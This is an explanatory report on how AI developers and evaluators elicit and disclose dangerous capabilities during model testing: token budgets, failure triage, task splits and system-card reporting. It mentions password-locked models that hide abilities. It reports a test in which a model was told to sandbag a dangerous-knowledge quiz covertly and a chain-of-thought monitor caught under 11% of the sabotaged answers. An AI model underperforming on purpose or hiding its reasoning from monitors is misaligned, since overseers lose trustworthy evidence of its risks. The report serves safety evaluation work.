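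One criterion that directly concerns elicitation is whether a company justifies its methods as thorough enough to match what threat actors could do. A promise to use "state-of-the-art" techniques would not be enough, because the company also has to relate its effort to an attacker's. This criterion is close to the first of the Code's two minimum tests.

Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. On risk treatment, the part of the assessment that includes monitoring a model's capabilities, the median was 21%, and combining the best practices would again have scored 54%. Most companies could therefore improve a good deal by adopting what their competitors already do, and Microsoft's paragraph on elicitation would be easy to adopt.

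These grades are weak evidence of how well any developer tests its models. Stelling and colleagues caution that they assessed only whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and that companies may not do what they have written. A developer with excellent private methods and a vague framework would score badly. The benchmark is also demanding because it comes from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field.

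The study also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Anthropic did give reasons for dropping its 1% and sixfold rules. But its top score was for the policy that told testers to match realistic attackers, and the company replaced that policy two months after the study appeared.

### When a developer can't rule a capability out

Several developers now apply stronger safeguards before they know that a model needs them, a practice known as precautionary activation. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

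In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, without having established that the model had reached the capability threshold that requires them. Anthropic later described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

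OpenAI took the same approach to biology with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In a 2026 post on cyber capabilities, OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards as models approached the biology threshold and is "applying the same principle here".

Elicitation arguably matters less now. A capability that testers missed does less damage if safeguards against it are already in place. The burden of proof has also moved. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a developer with thin evidence should have to add safeguards, so careless testing would no longer make release easier. Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further for basic chemical and biological weapons, committing the company to keep protections at least as strong as the current ones.

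This is a good argument for the models and risks it covers. But the rule works only if testers do enough to reveal their uncertainty about what a model can do, and weak elicitation can hide that uncertainty. In the earlier example of the hacking test with a threshold of 50 tasks, a company that saw a score of 8 would see no need for caution, while a company that had used a coding agent and seen 31 might well wonder how a better agent would score.

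When a developer declares that a model is still below a threshold, that claim depends entirely on the tests behind it, even if the model has precautionary safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company, after moving a model up to ASL-3, to confirm that the model didn't need ASL-4. This meant ruling out, for example, that the model could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Testers at that level have to match a far better equipped attacker, so their elicitation has to be better too.

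In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a partial precaution, because Anthropic still maintained that the model had not crossed it.

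Cost limits how far developers can extend the practice. Anthropic found the ASL-3 safeguards affordable, but it warns that this may not hold at higher levels, where a company might need protection against the most capable nation-states. A developer that would need years to build the safeguards, or couldn't build them alone, is more likely to claim that its model lacks the capabilities that require them. The main evidence for that claim is then the developer's own elicitation.

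## How do independent evaluators and government institutes say elicitation should be done?

Several organizations outside the AI companies have described how to do elicitation well. METR published the first detailed procedure in March 2024. AISI later wrote a protocol for its own staff. NIST released a draft guide in January 2026, and an international network of government institutes published a best-practice document that July. None of these documents is binding on developers, but the AI Office could use them to judge whether a provider's elicitation reached the state of the art.

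### METR's procedure

METR (2024) wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without making testers do all of that work. Testers therefore do basic elicitation, study the remaining failures, and treat each one according to how easily someone could fix it.

Even basic elicitation is fairly demanding. Testers fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. They give it their best scaffold, with at least a command line, room to reason step by step, and a way to handle tasks too long for the model to read at once. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that scores highest.

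Testers then work on a development set of tasks, separate from the test set that produces the final score. They read the failed runs and sort the failures by cause. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability, and a small fix would remove it on almost any task. For example, the model refuses, the scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions, or the model submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. A real failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR also recognises tradeoffs, where an easy fix for one task may do harm on others. For example, if a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, telling it to hurry would hurt it on tasks that need care.

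| Failure | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Try in good faith to fix it with training or a better scaffold | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | Look for a fix that works across tasks | Leave it as a failure, or treat it as spurious |

A failed run counts as a success if the problem is easy to fix, because an attacker or a customer will soon find the fix, which makes the failure weak evidence about the risk. The rule also means that a developer gains nothing from a broken tool.

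Testers can stop working on the development set once they have dealt with the spurious failures and every other major type of failure. They can also stop after addressing the five biggest causes of failure if fixing those only brings up new ones.

METR lists warning signs to check before relying on a score. Failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests overfitting, meaning that testers have adapted the setup to particular tasks. If the score drops significantly after testers exclude or rerun some attempts, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. It also recommends trying the whole procedure first on a familiar model, and perhaps on a "password-locked" one, trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

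At the end, testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough to cover further elicitation. METR would ideally have someone check these declarations later by asking another team to beat the score and comparing the projected abilities with what agents turn out to do. METR doesn't specify the margin's size, which depends on what the developer plans to do with the model.

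The weak point of this approach is sorting spurious failures from real ones. Testers who mistake a spurious failure for a real one underestimate the model, and those who make the opposite mistake overestimate it, as METR's *Resources* page acknowledges. Under METR's test, an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject should be able to spot a spurious mistake in the model's behaviour, and the mistake should recur in the same direction. This works for a refusal or a habit of giving up early, but it helps less when a model fails at a long task because its notes were too short, which could be a limit of the model or of the scaffold. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it published them.

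### From a list of failures to a time horizon

METR called these documents version 0.1. What it has changed most visibly since then is how it expresses a model's overall ability.

In the protocol that accompanied the guidelines, METR (2024) sorted tasks into levels by how long they take a human expert. Tasks at level 0 take one to four minutes, and each level up takes four times as long. Testers average the model's success rates within each level and add the averages to get a total, *L*. The model's "horizon" in hours is 4^*L* / 60. A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and zero above that, has an *L* of about 3.3 and a horizon of 1.7 hours.

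Because *L* is an exponent, small errors in elicitation have large effects on the horizon. If a better scaffold raised the success rate by 20 percentage points on each of five levels, *L* would rise by 1 and the horizon would quadruple.

In 2025 METR switched to a simpler definition, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate for the model. This "time horizon" has become a common measure of AI progress, and it depends on elicitation just as much as the earlier definition did.

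The 2024 protocol also gave developers a simple test for low risk. METR thought a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if its developer trained a successor with four times the effective compute. The leading models of 2026 have horizons far longer than one hour, so developers now have to argue about thresholds much closer to their models' abilities, where the quality of elicitation matters more.

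### What the government institutes add

METR's procedure focuses mostly on repairing failures, while AISI's focuses more on running elicitation as a proper experiment. Under AISI's protocol, researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They also guard against data leakage, where information about the test tasks gets into the tuning, and check whether the tuning and test tasks differ in kind.

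AISI's researchers also report techniques that didn't work, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the effort. Such a record could be just as useful to a regulator, because a developer that can show it tried ten reasonable techniques that made no difference has a much better case for ending its elicitation work than one that shows only its final setup.

The rest of AISI's checklist covers what it calls craftsmanship, such as fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms. This is realistic, but it means two competent teams could follow the checklist and still get different scores.

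NIST's voluntary guide, AI 800-2, uses the term "performance optimisation" for elicitation. It covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guide was probably still a draft in early December. The international network's July document links to the draft, and NIST's list of recent news doesn't include a final version, though it doesn't include the draft either.

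The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes and has ten members, including the EU, Britain, the United States and Japan. Its guide, *Best Practice*, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. The network completed the guide around the time of a July meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

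That scope leaves out much of what matters for dangerous capabilities. Tests in which a model acts as an agent are excluded, though the Network says many of its practices apply to them too, and it refers readers to NIST's draft and METR's 2024 protocol for more. It also excludes uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, and recommends a RAND paper, *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, on how to design them. In an uplift study the participants do much of the elicitation themselves, so a low result may only mean that they were bad at using the model. NIST is now working on this kind of test as well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a first draft for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. (SI is short for "super intelligence".)

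Some of the Network's most practical advice is about errors caused by model hosting and test setup rather than by prompts. Companies that host a model may run it with lower numerical precision or a shorter limit on how much it can read, so an evaluator can end up testing a weakened version. The Network recommends comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. It also warns that scores can be too high, because a model may search for the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment.

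### Splitting forty tasks

The Network considers tuning a setup on the tasks that produce the final score to be one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into separate groups: 2 to 5 for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. Evaluators shouldn't look at the last group until they have finished tuning.

Suppose an evaluator has 40 hacking tasks and wants to know whether a model can solve half of such tasks. (The results here are invented.) She uses 2 tasks for exploration, 28 for tuning and 10 for the final evaluation. She notices from the exploratory tasks that the model formats its commands wrongly, and corrects the instructions. On the tuning tasks, she tries different prompts, tools and budgets until the model solves 7 of the 28. Then she runs the model on the final 10 tasks, and it solves 3.

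Ten tasks are too few to estimate the model's success rate precisely. If the model had solved five of them, the 95% confidence interval would have run from 19% to 81%, or about 30 points either way. With all 40 tasks and the same success rate, the margin would have been about 15 points. Her result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, so it doesn't rule out 50%. To rule out 50%, the model would have to solve no more than one of ten tasks, or no more than 13 of 40.

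Under METR's protocol, she could not report this model as below the threshold. If a safety argument depends on 95% confidence and the interval still includes the threshold, testers either rerun the tasks until the interval excludes it, correcting for having checked several times, or treat the model as above the threshold. Rerunning the same ten tasks would measure the model's performance on them more precisely, but it would not show whether they are typical of hacking tasks in general, which is the bigger uncertainty here.

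She has better options. The Network says in a footnote that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. If 18 tasks are enough to tune on, she can hold out 20 and reduce the margin to about 22 points. Or she can tune on other tasks and keep all 40 for the final evaluation. METR similarly suggests using the public part of its task collection for development and the unpublished part for testing.

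She can also use the tuning score. Tuning usually inflates a score, because the evaluator has chosen whatever worked on those tasks. That is a problem when trying to show that a technique helps, but it makes a rule-out claim more cautious. The model solved only 7 of 28 tasks even after she tuned the setup on them, which puts its success rate with this setup at no more than about 45%. The tuning tasks therefore support the claim that the model is below 50%, even though the held-out tasks can't do so alone. The held-out tasks are still a useful check, because a setup that fits the tuning tasks too closely may do worse on new tasks than a plainer one. When METR suspects this, it recommends also testing a less closely fitted version.

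Suppose also that one of the seven failures on the final tasks was a refusal. Under METR's rules, she would have to correct it, and if she counted it as a success, the score would rise from 3 to 4 out of 10. The Network recommends reading the failed runs but lets evaluators decide whether a problem justifies a rerun. METR's rule is better suited to dangerous capabilities, because an evaluator who would rather see a low score could otherwise decide that no problem justifies a rerun, and with only ten tasks, each decision can change the score by ten percentage points.

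### The evidence on budgets

Most of this advice rests on experience. The advice to allow large inference budgets has experiments behind it, and the most relevant are AISI's.

In AISI's study with Irregular, each organisation used part of its private collection of hacking tasks to test leading models, some released before November 2025 and some during that month. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed earlier work so that a model could continue after filling its context window.

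The recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If it did, a developer with a 20% threshold who tested only up to 2 million tokens would wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold.

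AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, and it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. It also warned that the result might not hold outside hacking.

AISI's follow-up extended the result to other fields. On two sets of programming tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. In the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, token use rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. A task that takes a person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed AISI's simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below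 30 million tokens, so a failure at 5 million tokens on a task like that is almost no evidence of what the model can do.

The gains from larger budgets seem to depend on whether the model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. That would explain why larger budgets hardly helped on medical conversations. A biology test of written questions may therefore need a smaller budget than a hacking test, but evaluators should test this before assuming it.

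None of this takes sophisticated engineering, and McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods in the technical paper behind the follow-up. They set budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amounts. Whenever a run passed 130,000 tokens of working text, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could resubmit its answer up to 999 times, and a second model ended the run if several answers in a row were essentially the same. Since these methods are published and easy to copy, a developer would find it hard to argue that they fall outside the state of the art.

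### The upper bound or the relevant level?

AISI's protocol is for testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". METR aims slightly lower, at what a moderate amount of elicitation could reach. The Network defines elicitation as bringing out a model's abilities to a level relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, and adds that this "does not always mean trying to assess the upper-bound".

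This makes sense for the Network's readers. A bank that wants to know how well a model will answer customers' questions, for example, doesn't need to know the best result a team of engineers could get in a month.

The EU's duty is stricter, because the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation and a measurement of the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained". A provider covered by the Code should not be able to defend a modest effort by quoting the Network's definition, even though the EU is a member of the Network. The Network lets the purpose of a test determine the level of elicitation, and the law has already set the purpose for these providers. The Network itself suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk and average scores for typical performance.

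### The same settings or the best settings?

The Network says grading should always be the same, but the way a model produces its answers can vary with the purpose of the test. A buyer comparing two models wants both tested in the same way, while a tester looking for danger wants each model at its best. That may mean using different prompts and tools for each model, since testers learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that suits it badly. METR, which was concerned only with danger, has testers use the best version available.

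AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task in its regular estimates of how quickly hacking ability is growing, so that results remain comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Even with that limit, AISI found that two models from earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the collection. To estimate the most that models can do, it now also reports results at much larger token budgets.

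Identical settings can still skew comparisons, however, because newer models gain more from a large token budget. A small common budget therefore hides part of their lead. AISI found that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete grew about 60% faster over the past year when measured with a budget of 50 million tokens rather than 2.5 million.

This matters for the EU's exemption for "similarly safe" models, which a provider can claim by showing that a new model scores no higher than an older one. Giving both models the same small budget looks fair but makes the exemption easier to claim. Comparing them at several budgets would be better, and a gap that widens as the budget grows would be a reason to doubt the claim.

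### When to stop

METR mainly asks testers whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the score. This is a good question because it doesn't require proof that no further improvement is possible, and someone can check the answer by hiring another team. But testers are judging their own work, and a team that doesn't know of a technique that would raise the score will sincerely say no.

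METR was more definite about budgets, proposing that testers allow computation worth at least twice what a human would be paid to do the task. Anthropic's 2023 policy put eight hours of an expert's time at about $1,000, so METR's rule would allow at least $2,000 for an eight-hour task. AISI's long runs cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. So even the budgets AISI considers large are small compared to METR's proposal, mainly because computation has remained much cheaper than skilled labour.

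AISI prefers to look at the results. It plots the score against the budget and treats the score as only a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test ends. It is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model continues to solve harder tasks when given more computation. This is the most objective stopping rule available, and an outsider could check it from a single graph. But it tests only whether the budget was large enough. A curve can also flatten because the scaffold is bad, and a better scaffold might make it rise again.

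On some tests, such as AISI's simulated network attacks, performance kept rising with computation and showed no plateau. Testers then need another way to decide when to stop. Irregular has proposed looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests that testers look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, where they learn the most without overspending.

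The lowest point shows the budget at which an attack is cheapest, but attackers may spend more. A gang that expects a ransom of several hundred thousand dollars can afford many expensive failures, and the tasks a model solves only late in a long run may be the most dangerous. Where the curve is still rising, testers should base the budget on the attacker in their scenario. If they can't afford that, they have to estimate the rest of the curve and widen their safety margin accordingly. AISI is working on ways to forecast such results from cheaper runs, but still considers it an open question whether anyone can do so reliably.

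## How much do developers disclose about their elicitation?

A team that follows METR's or AISI's procedure produces a detailed record of its prompts, tools, budgets, failed runs and abandoned techniques, but the public sees only what the developer puts in its system card. Developers have published more of this record since 2025, but usually not enough for an outsider to judge whether the elicitation was adequate.

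### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) but not uplift studies or red-teaming. The three lead authors each drafted a version, starting from an older checklist. They merged the drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a late draft to score two real reports, to check whether their scores agreed.

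STREAM has 28 criteria, though some apply only to certain kinds of test. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting its minimum, and nothing otherwise. Three criteria concern elicitation:

| Criterion | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was the released one, and which safeguards each had | An estimate of how the released model's abilities differ, if the developer tested only other versions |
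| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the result |
| Techniques | For each test, the prompting, sampling, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | How testers designed the prompts, what data they fine-tuned on, the limits on tokens or time, and sampling settings |

A developer that wrote "we asked the model to reason step by step, gave it web search but no scaffold, and took the best of five answers" would earn roughly half a point for techniques. McCaslin and colleagues also wrote a sample answer for an imaginary developer that deserves full credit. It gives limits of 16,384 tokens and 120 seconds per answer, names the scientific databases the model could search, and mentions that six researchers worked on elicitation for eight weeks. STREAM doesn't require that last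 detail, which resembles the count of engineering hours that the EU Code's drafters abandoned.

Readers need to know which version of a model was tested, because removing its refusals can also lower its scores. In two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the "helpful-only" version without them. The training that removes refusals may have damaged the model's abilities, so a low score from a helpful-only version may understate what the model can do.

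Another criterion, in the group on model performance, is just as useful for judging elicitation. It calls for results under other test conditions, such as with different tools. In McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical example, the model scores 47% in the standard setup, 53% with a better scaffold, and 64% when it also has longer limits and is scored on the best of five answers. A reader who saw all three scores would realise that the model might do even better with more elicitation.

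### Three reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared three developers' reports with the STREAM standard. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write the standard, but they asked the companies to comment on their judgements before finalising them.

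They scored each test separately and gave no total for a whole report:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

These figures are generous, because they count a partly met criterion the same as a fully met one. Reed and colleagues also looked for the best example of each criterion across all the reports. They found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one report, and eight of those were fully met.

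No report met the other seven criteria, including the one on elicitation techniques. Reed and colleagues say that many reports give some basic information about elicitation, but that readers may need more detail to know whether a score is close to the model's true ability.

Another of their examples shows that a setup can mislead readers even when the developer discloses it. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer to each question, and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI wasn't hiding anything, since it had named the format it used and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation. But a reader could easily have concluded from OpenAI's results that o3 knew no more virology than o1. A provider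 claiming the EU's exemption for "similarly safe" models would rely on this kind of comparison.

Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for the models of 2026. The nearest substitute covers more companies in less detail.

### Who describes any elicitation at all?

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety twice a year, and one of its indicators is how clearly a company explains its elicitation. In the Winter 2025 edition, it found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their elicitation. It marked the other five companies, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, "Not Mentioned".

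The three descriptions differed a good deal. Google DeepMind reported making 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests, and it gave the number and length of its runs in machine-learning tests. OpenAI reported making 12 attempts on hacking tasks, but its GPT-5 system card didn't specify which tests used its helpful-only versions, scaffolds and special prompts.

The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies. Meta and xAI now describe some elicitation. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still don't, and neither does Mistral, which is new to the index.

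Meta's disclosure improved the most. For its model Muse Spark, it reported results for 1 to 30 attempts on a set of hacking tasks, with up to 100 submitted answers per task. It also described the model's tools, how it condensed long runs, and how it used helpful-only versions of the model. Meta disclosed that it ran its most sensitive chemical and biological tests on an isolated computer cluster without external tools, which makes those results a lower bound on the model's capabilities. This detail is valuable because readers can see where the elicitation was weakest.

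xAI's entry contains a single technique, the use of versions without safeguards. The indicator therefore puts Meta's long account and xAI's short one in the same broad group.

The index found almost nothing on dangerous capability evaluations from the four companies marked "Not Mentioned", so there was little elicitation to describe. Z.ai published a hacking score, but presented it as a measure of performance rather than risk. Mistral has signed the EU's Code, so it may have to describe its elicitation to the AI Office in a confidential Model Report.

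Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions a mode with more reasoning and refers readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for evaluation details. STREAM would give no credit for those details because it counts only what is in a single document. This rule is strict, but a reader of the older report can't be sure that testers used the same setup on the newer model.

### Two system cards from 2026

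The table below compares the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) with those in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, a model from earlier that year. The information on Anthropic's card comes from a Future of Life Institute summary, which gives examples, so the card may contain details that the summary leaves out.

| | GPT-6 Astra, biology | Claude Opus 4.7, biology | Claude Opus 4.7, hacking |
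|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | No number for the virology and protocol tests | Not in the summary | 10 per task on one set of tasks, 5 per type of browser crash on another |
| Tools | Scaffolding "where relevant" | Biology and search tools for long tasks | A test program imitating part of the Firefox browser, and a tool for reasoning between steps |
| Budget | Estimated costs, but no stated limit for the virology and protocol tests | Extended reasoning in most tests | Default effort, without extended reasoning |
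| Version | Astra with its refusal training | Several versions, including helpful-only ones | Not in the summary |
| Refusals | Two scores, one counting refusals as successes | Helpful-only versions | Not in the summary |

Readers can work out a little more from the scores. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 55.78% on 322 virology questions, each marked right or wrong. That would be 179.6 correct answers, which a single run can't produce, so the score presumably combines several runs. OpenAI doesn't explain how, but an average of five runs would fit exactly, with 898 correct answers out of 1,610. If the score is such an average, it shows how well the model usually does, and someone who could try five times and recognise a correct answer might do better.

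OpenAI's treatment of refusals is much clearer. Astra scored 63.33% by ordinary marking on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, where the threshold was 80%. It scored 90.00% when OpenAI also counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, much as METR's rule on spurious failures would. That means it got 38 questions right and 6 wrong, and refused or gave incomplete answers to the other 16. To reach the threshold without refusing, it would need to get 10 of those 16 right. It probably would, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, unless it had refused the hardest questions.

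Counting refusals as successes is the cautious choice, but the score becomes less informative as refusals increase, because a model that refused every question would score 100% whatever it knew. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in Astra's reported scores to its safety training. Testing a helpful-only version would have made it easier to see how much the model's knowledge had grown.

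The uncertainty has little effect on OpenAI's decision here, because the company already applies its "High" biology safeguards to Astra. Elicitation matters more for its claim that Astra is below the "Critical" level, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four tests that OpenAI now uses for this level. In the introduction to its capability tests, OpenAI says that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods", that the results are a lower bound, and that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more. This is honest, but readers can't learn from it whether OpenAI spent an afternoon or two months on elicitation.

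For Opus 4.7, the main open question is how a larger budget would have affected the hacking results. It would hardly matter on one set of 35 tasks, where the model already scored 96%, but it could matter on harder tasks, where AISI found that recent models gain a lot from larger budgets. Anthropic also experimented with reducing the model's hacking abilities during training, and the summary doesn't show how much of that ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for hacking, so the company wasn't formally claiming to have ruled out a dangerous level of ability. The summary also leaves the scoring method unclear, describing the 35-task test as pass@10 in one place and as pass@1 with ten trials in another.

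OpenAI's most useful disclosure about elicitation may be that its monitor missed most of the answers Astra got wrong on purpose. This weakens OpenAI's own evidence, but readers learn more from it about how far to trust a low score than they would from a list of prompts. OpenAI told Astra to score badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought caught less than 11% of the sabotaged answers, compared with nearly all of them for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to instruct Astra to do this, but it writes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

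OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate headings for tests that inform a threshold decision and tests that are only informational. STREAM calls for this distinction, which shows readers which tests' elicitation they should examine most closely.

Claims made outside the leading companies also often lack good evidence. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims from Hugging Face model cards and a public series of benchmark reports. Only 26% of the safety claims had good support, and 28% had none.

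### Reasons for silence

Developers have some good reasons to withhold details. An exact account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would help other people do the same, and publishing training examples that improved the model's virology skills would be more dangerous still. But this argument doesn't apply to the number of attempts, the token limit or whether testers used a helpful-only version, because these details would be almost useless to an attacker. AISI has published its token limit (50 million), and Meta has published its number of attempts (30).

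Trade secrets are sometimes a stronger reason to withhold details. A scaffold that makes a model better at hacking may also be part of a product, but the developer can still list the scaffold's tools and limits without publishing its code. Disclosure is harder when the valuable part is an idea, such as a new way of training a model for long tasks, because even a short description could alert a competitor to it.

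Reporting also takes time, and developers have little of it just before a release. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit this burden by providing a three-page template, and they found that many criteria needed only a few sentences. Testers already know the token limits and tools because they had to choose them to run the test. Repeating a test under other conditions takes longer, but a developer can get full credit under STREAM by explaining why it didn't repeat the test.

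California's SB 53 gives developers a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague, and may also give them one to keep their system cards vague. A regulator could weaken that incentive by requiring developers to disclose the facts about their elicitation.

STREAM lets developers leave out details that really are sensitive without losing credit, provided they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Reed and colleagues recommend this for elicitation in particular, with the body checking that testers followed best practice and saying so publicly. Under the Code, developers already give the AI Office these details in the Model Report, but readers would still need the public statement.

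Such a statement is worth little unless it explains how much the reviewers saw and did. AISI's contribution to the Astra card is a good example, although it concerns monitoring of the model's reasoning, not elicitation. AISI says it had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of the model as an agent, and it makes no claim about how well monitoring works overall. Readers also need to know who paid the reviewers. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators.

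### Full marks for a bad test

STREAM measures only reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report can comply with it even if the evaluation was badly flawed. Suppose two developers use the same 100 virology questions. The first gives its ordinary model one attempt at each question, with no tools and a limit of 1,000 tokens. It reports a score of 30 and publishes all these settings, the number of refusals and its reasons for not trying harder. The second spends six weeks on a helpful-only version with search tools and several scaffolds. It also reports 30, but describes its method only as "custom elicitation".

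The first developer could earn full marks on all three elicitation criteria and the second would earn almost none, even though the second developer's score is much better evidence that its model lacks the ability. Readers have no way to know this, but they can see what is wrong with the first test, and anyone with suitable access can rerun it with tools and a larger budget.

In real cases, the quality of testing is harder to separate from the quality of reporting. Meta's move from "Not Mentioned" to a detailed account could reflect better testing, better reporting or both. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that because it relies on public information, it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' reports are truthful. Its praise for Anthropic's "strong elicitation" in some tests has the same limitation. *AI companies' eval reports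 mostly don't support their claims*, from the watchdog project AI Lab Watch, argues that the visible signs often suggest poor elicitation, though public information is too thin for a systematic analysis. Telling bad testing from bad reporting usually requires someone outside the company to rerun the test and compare the scores.

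## When have outsiders found reported results too low?

If outsiders rerun a developer's test and get a higher score from the same model, the developer may have under-elicited it. The score could also be higher because the outsiders allowed more time, marked the answers differently or kept only their best run. In one well-known case from 2024, the original setup was clearly at fault. The cases from 2025 are less clear when one reads the original reports.

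### Meta's hacking tests

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of security tests from Meta, some of which measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. Meta generated many of the flawed programs at random so that no model could have memorised the answers. In the buffer overflow tests, the model has to write an input too long for the memory reserved for it, so that the excess overwrites a nearby number. The model earns half a point for changing the number and a full point for changing it to a value in a required range.

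OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05, and most other models scored zero. From all the exploitation tests, Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

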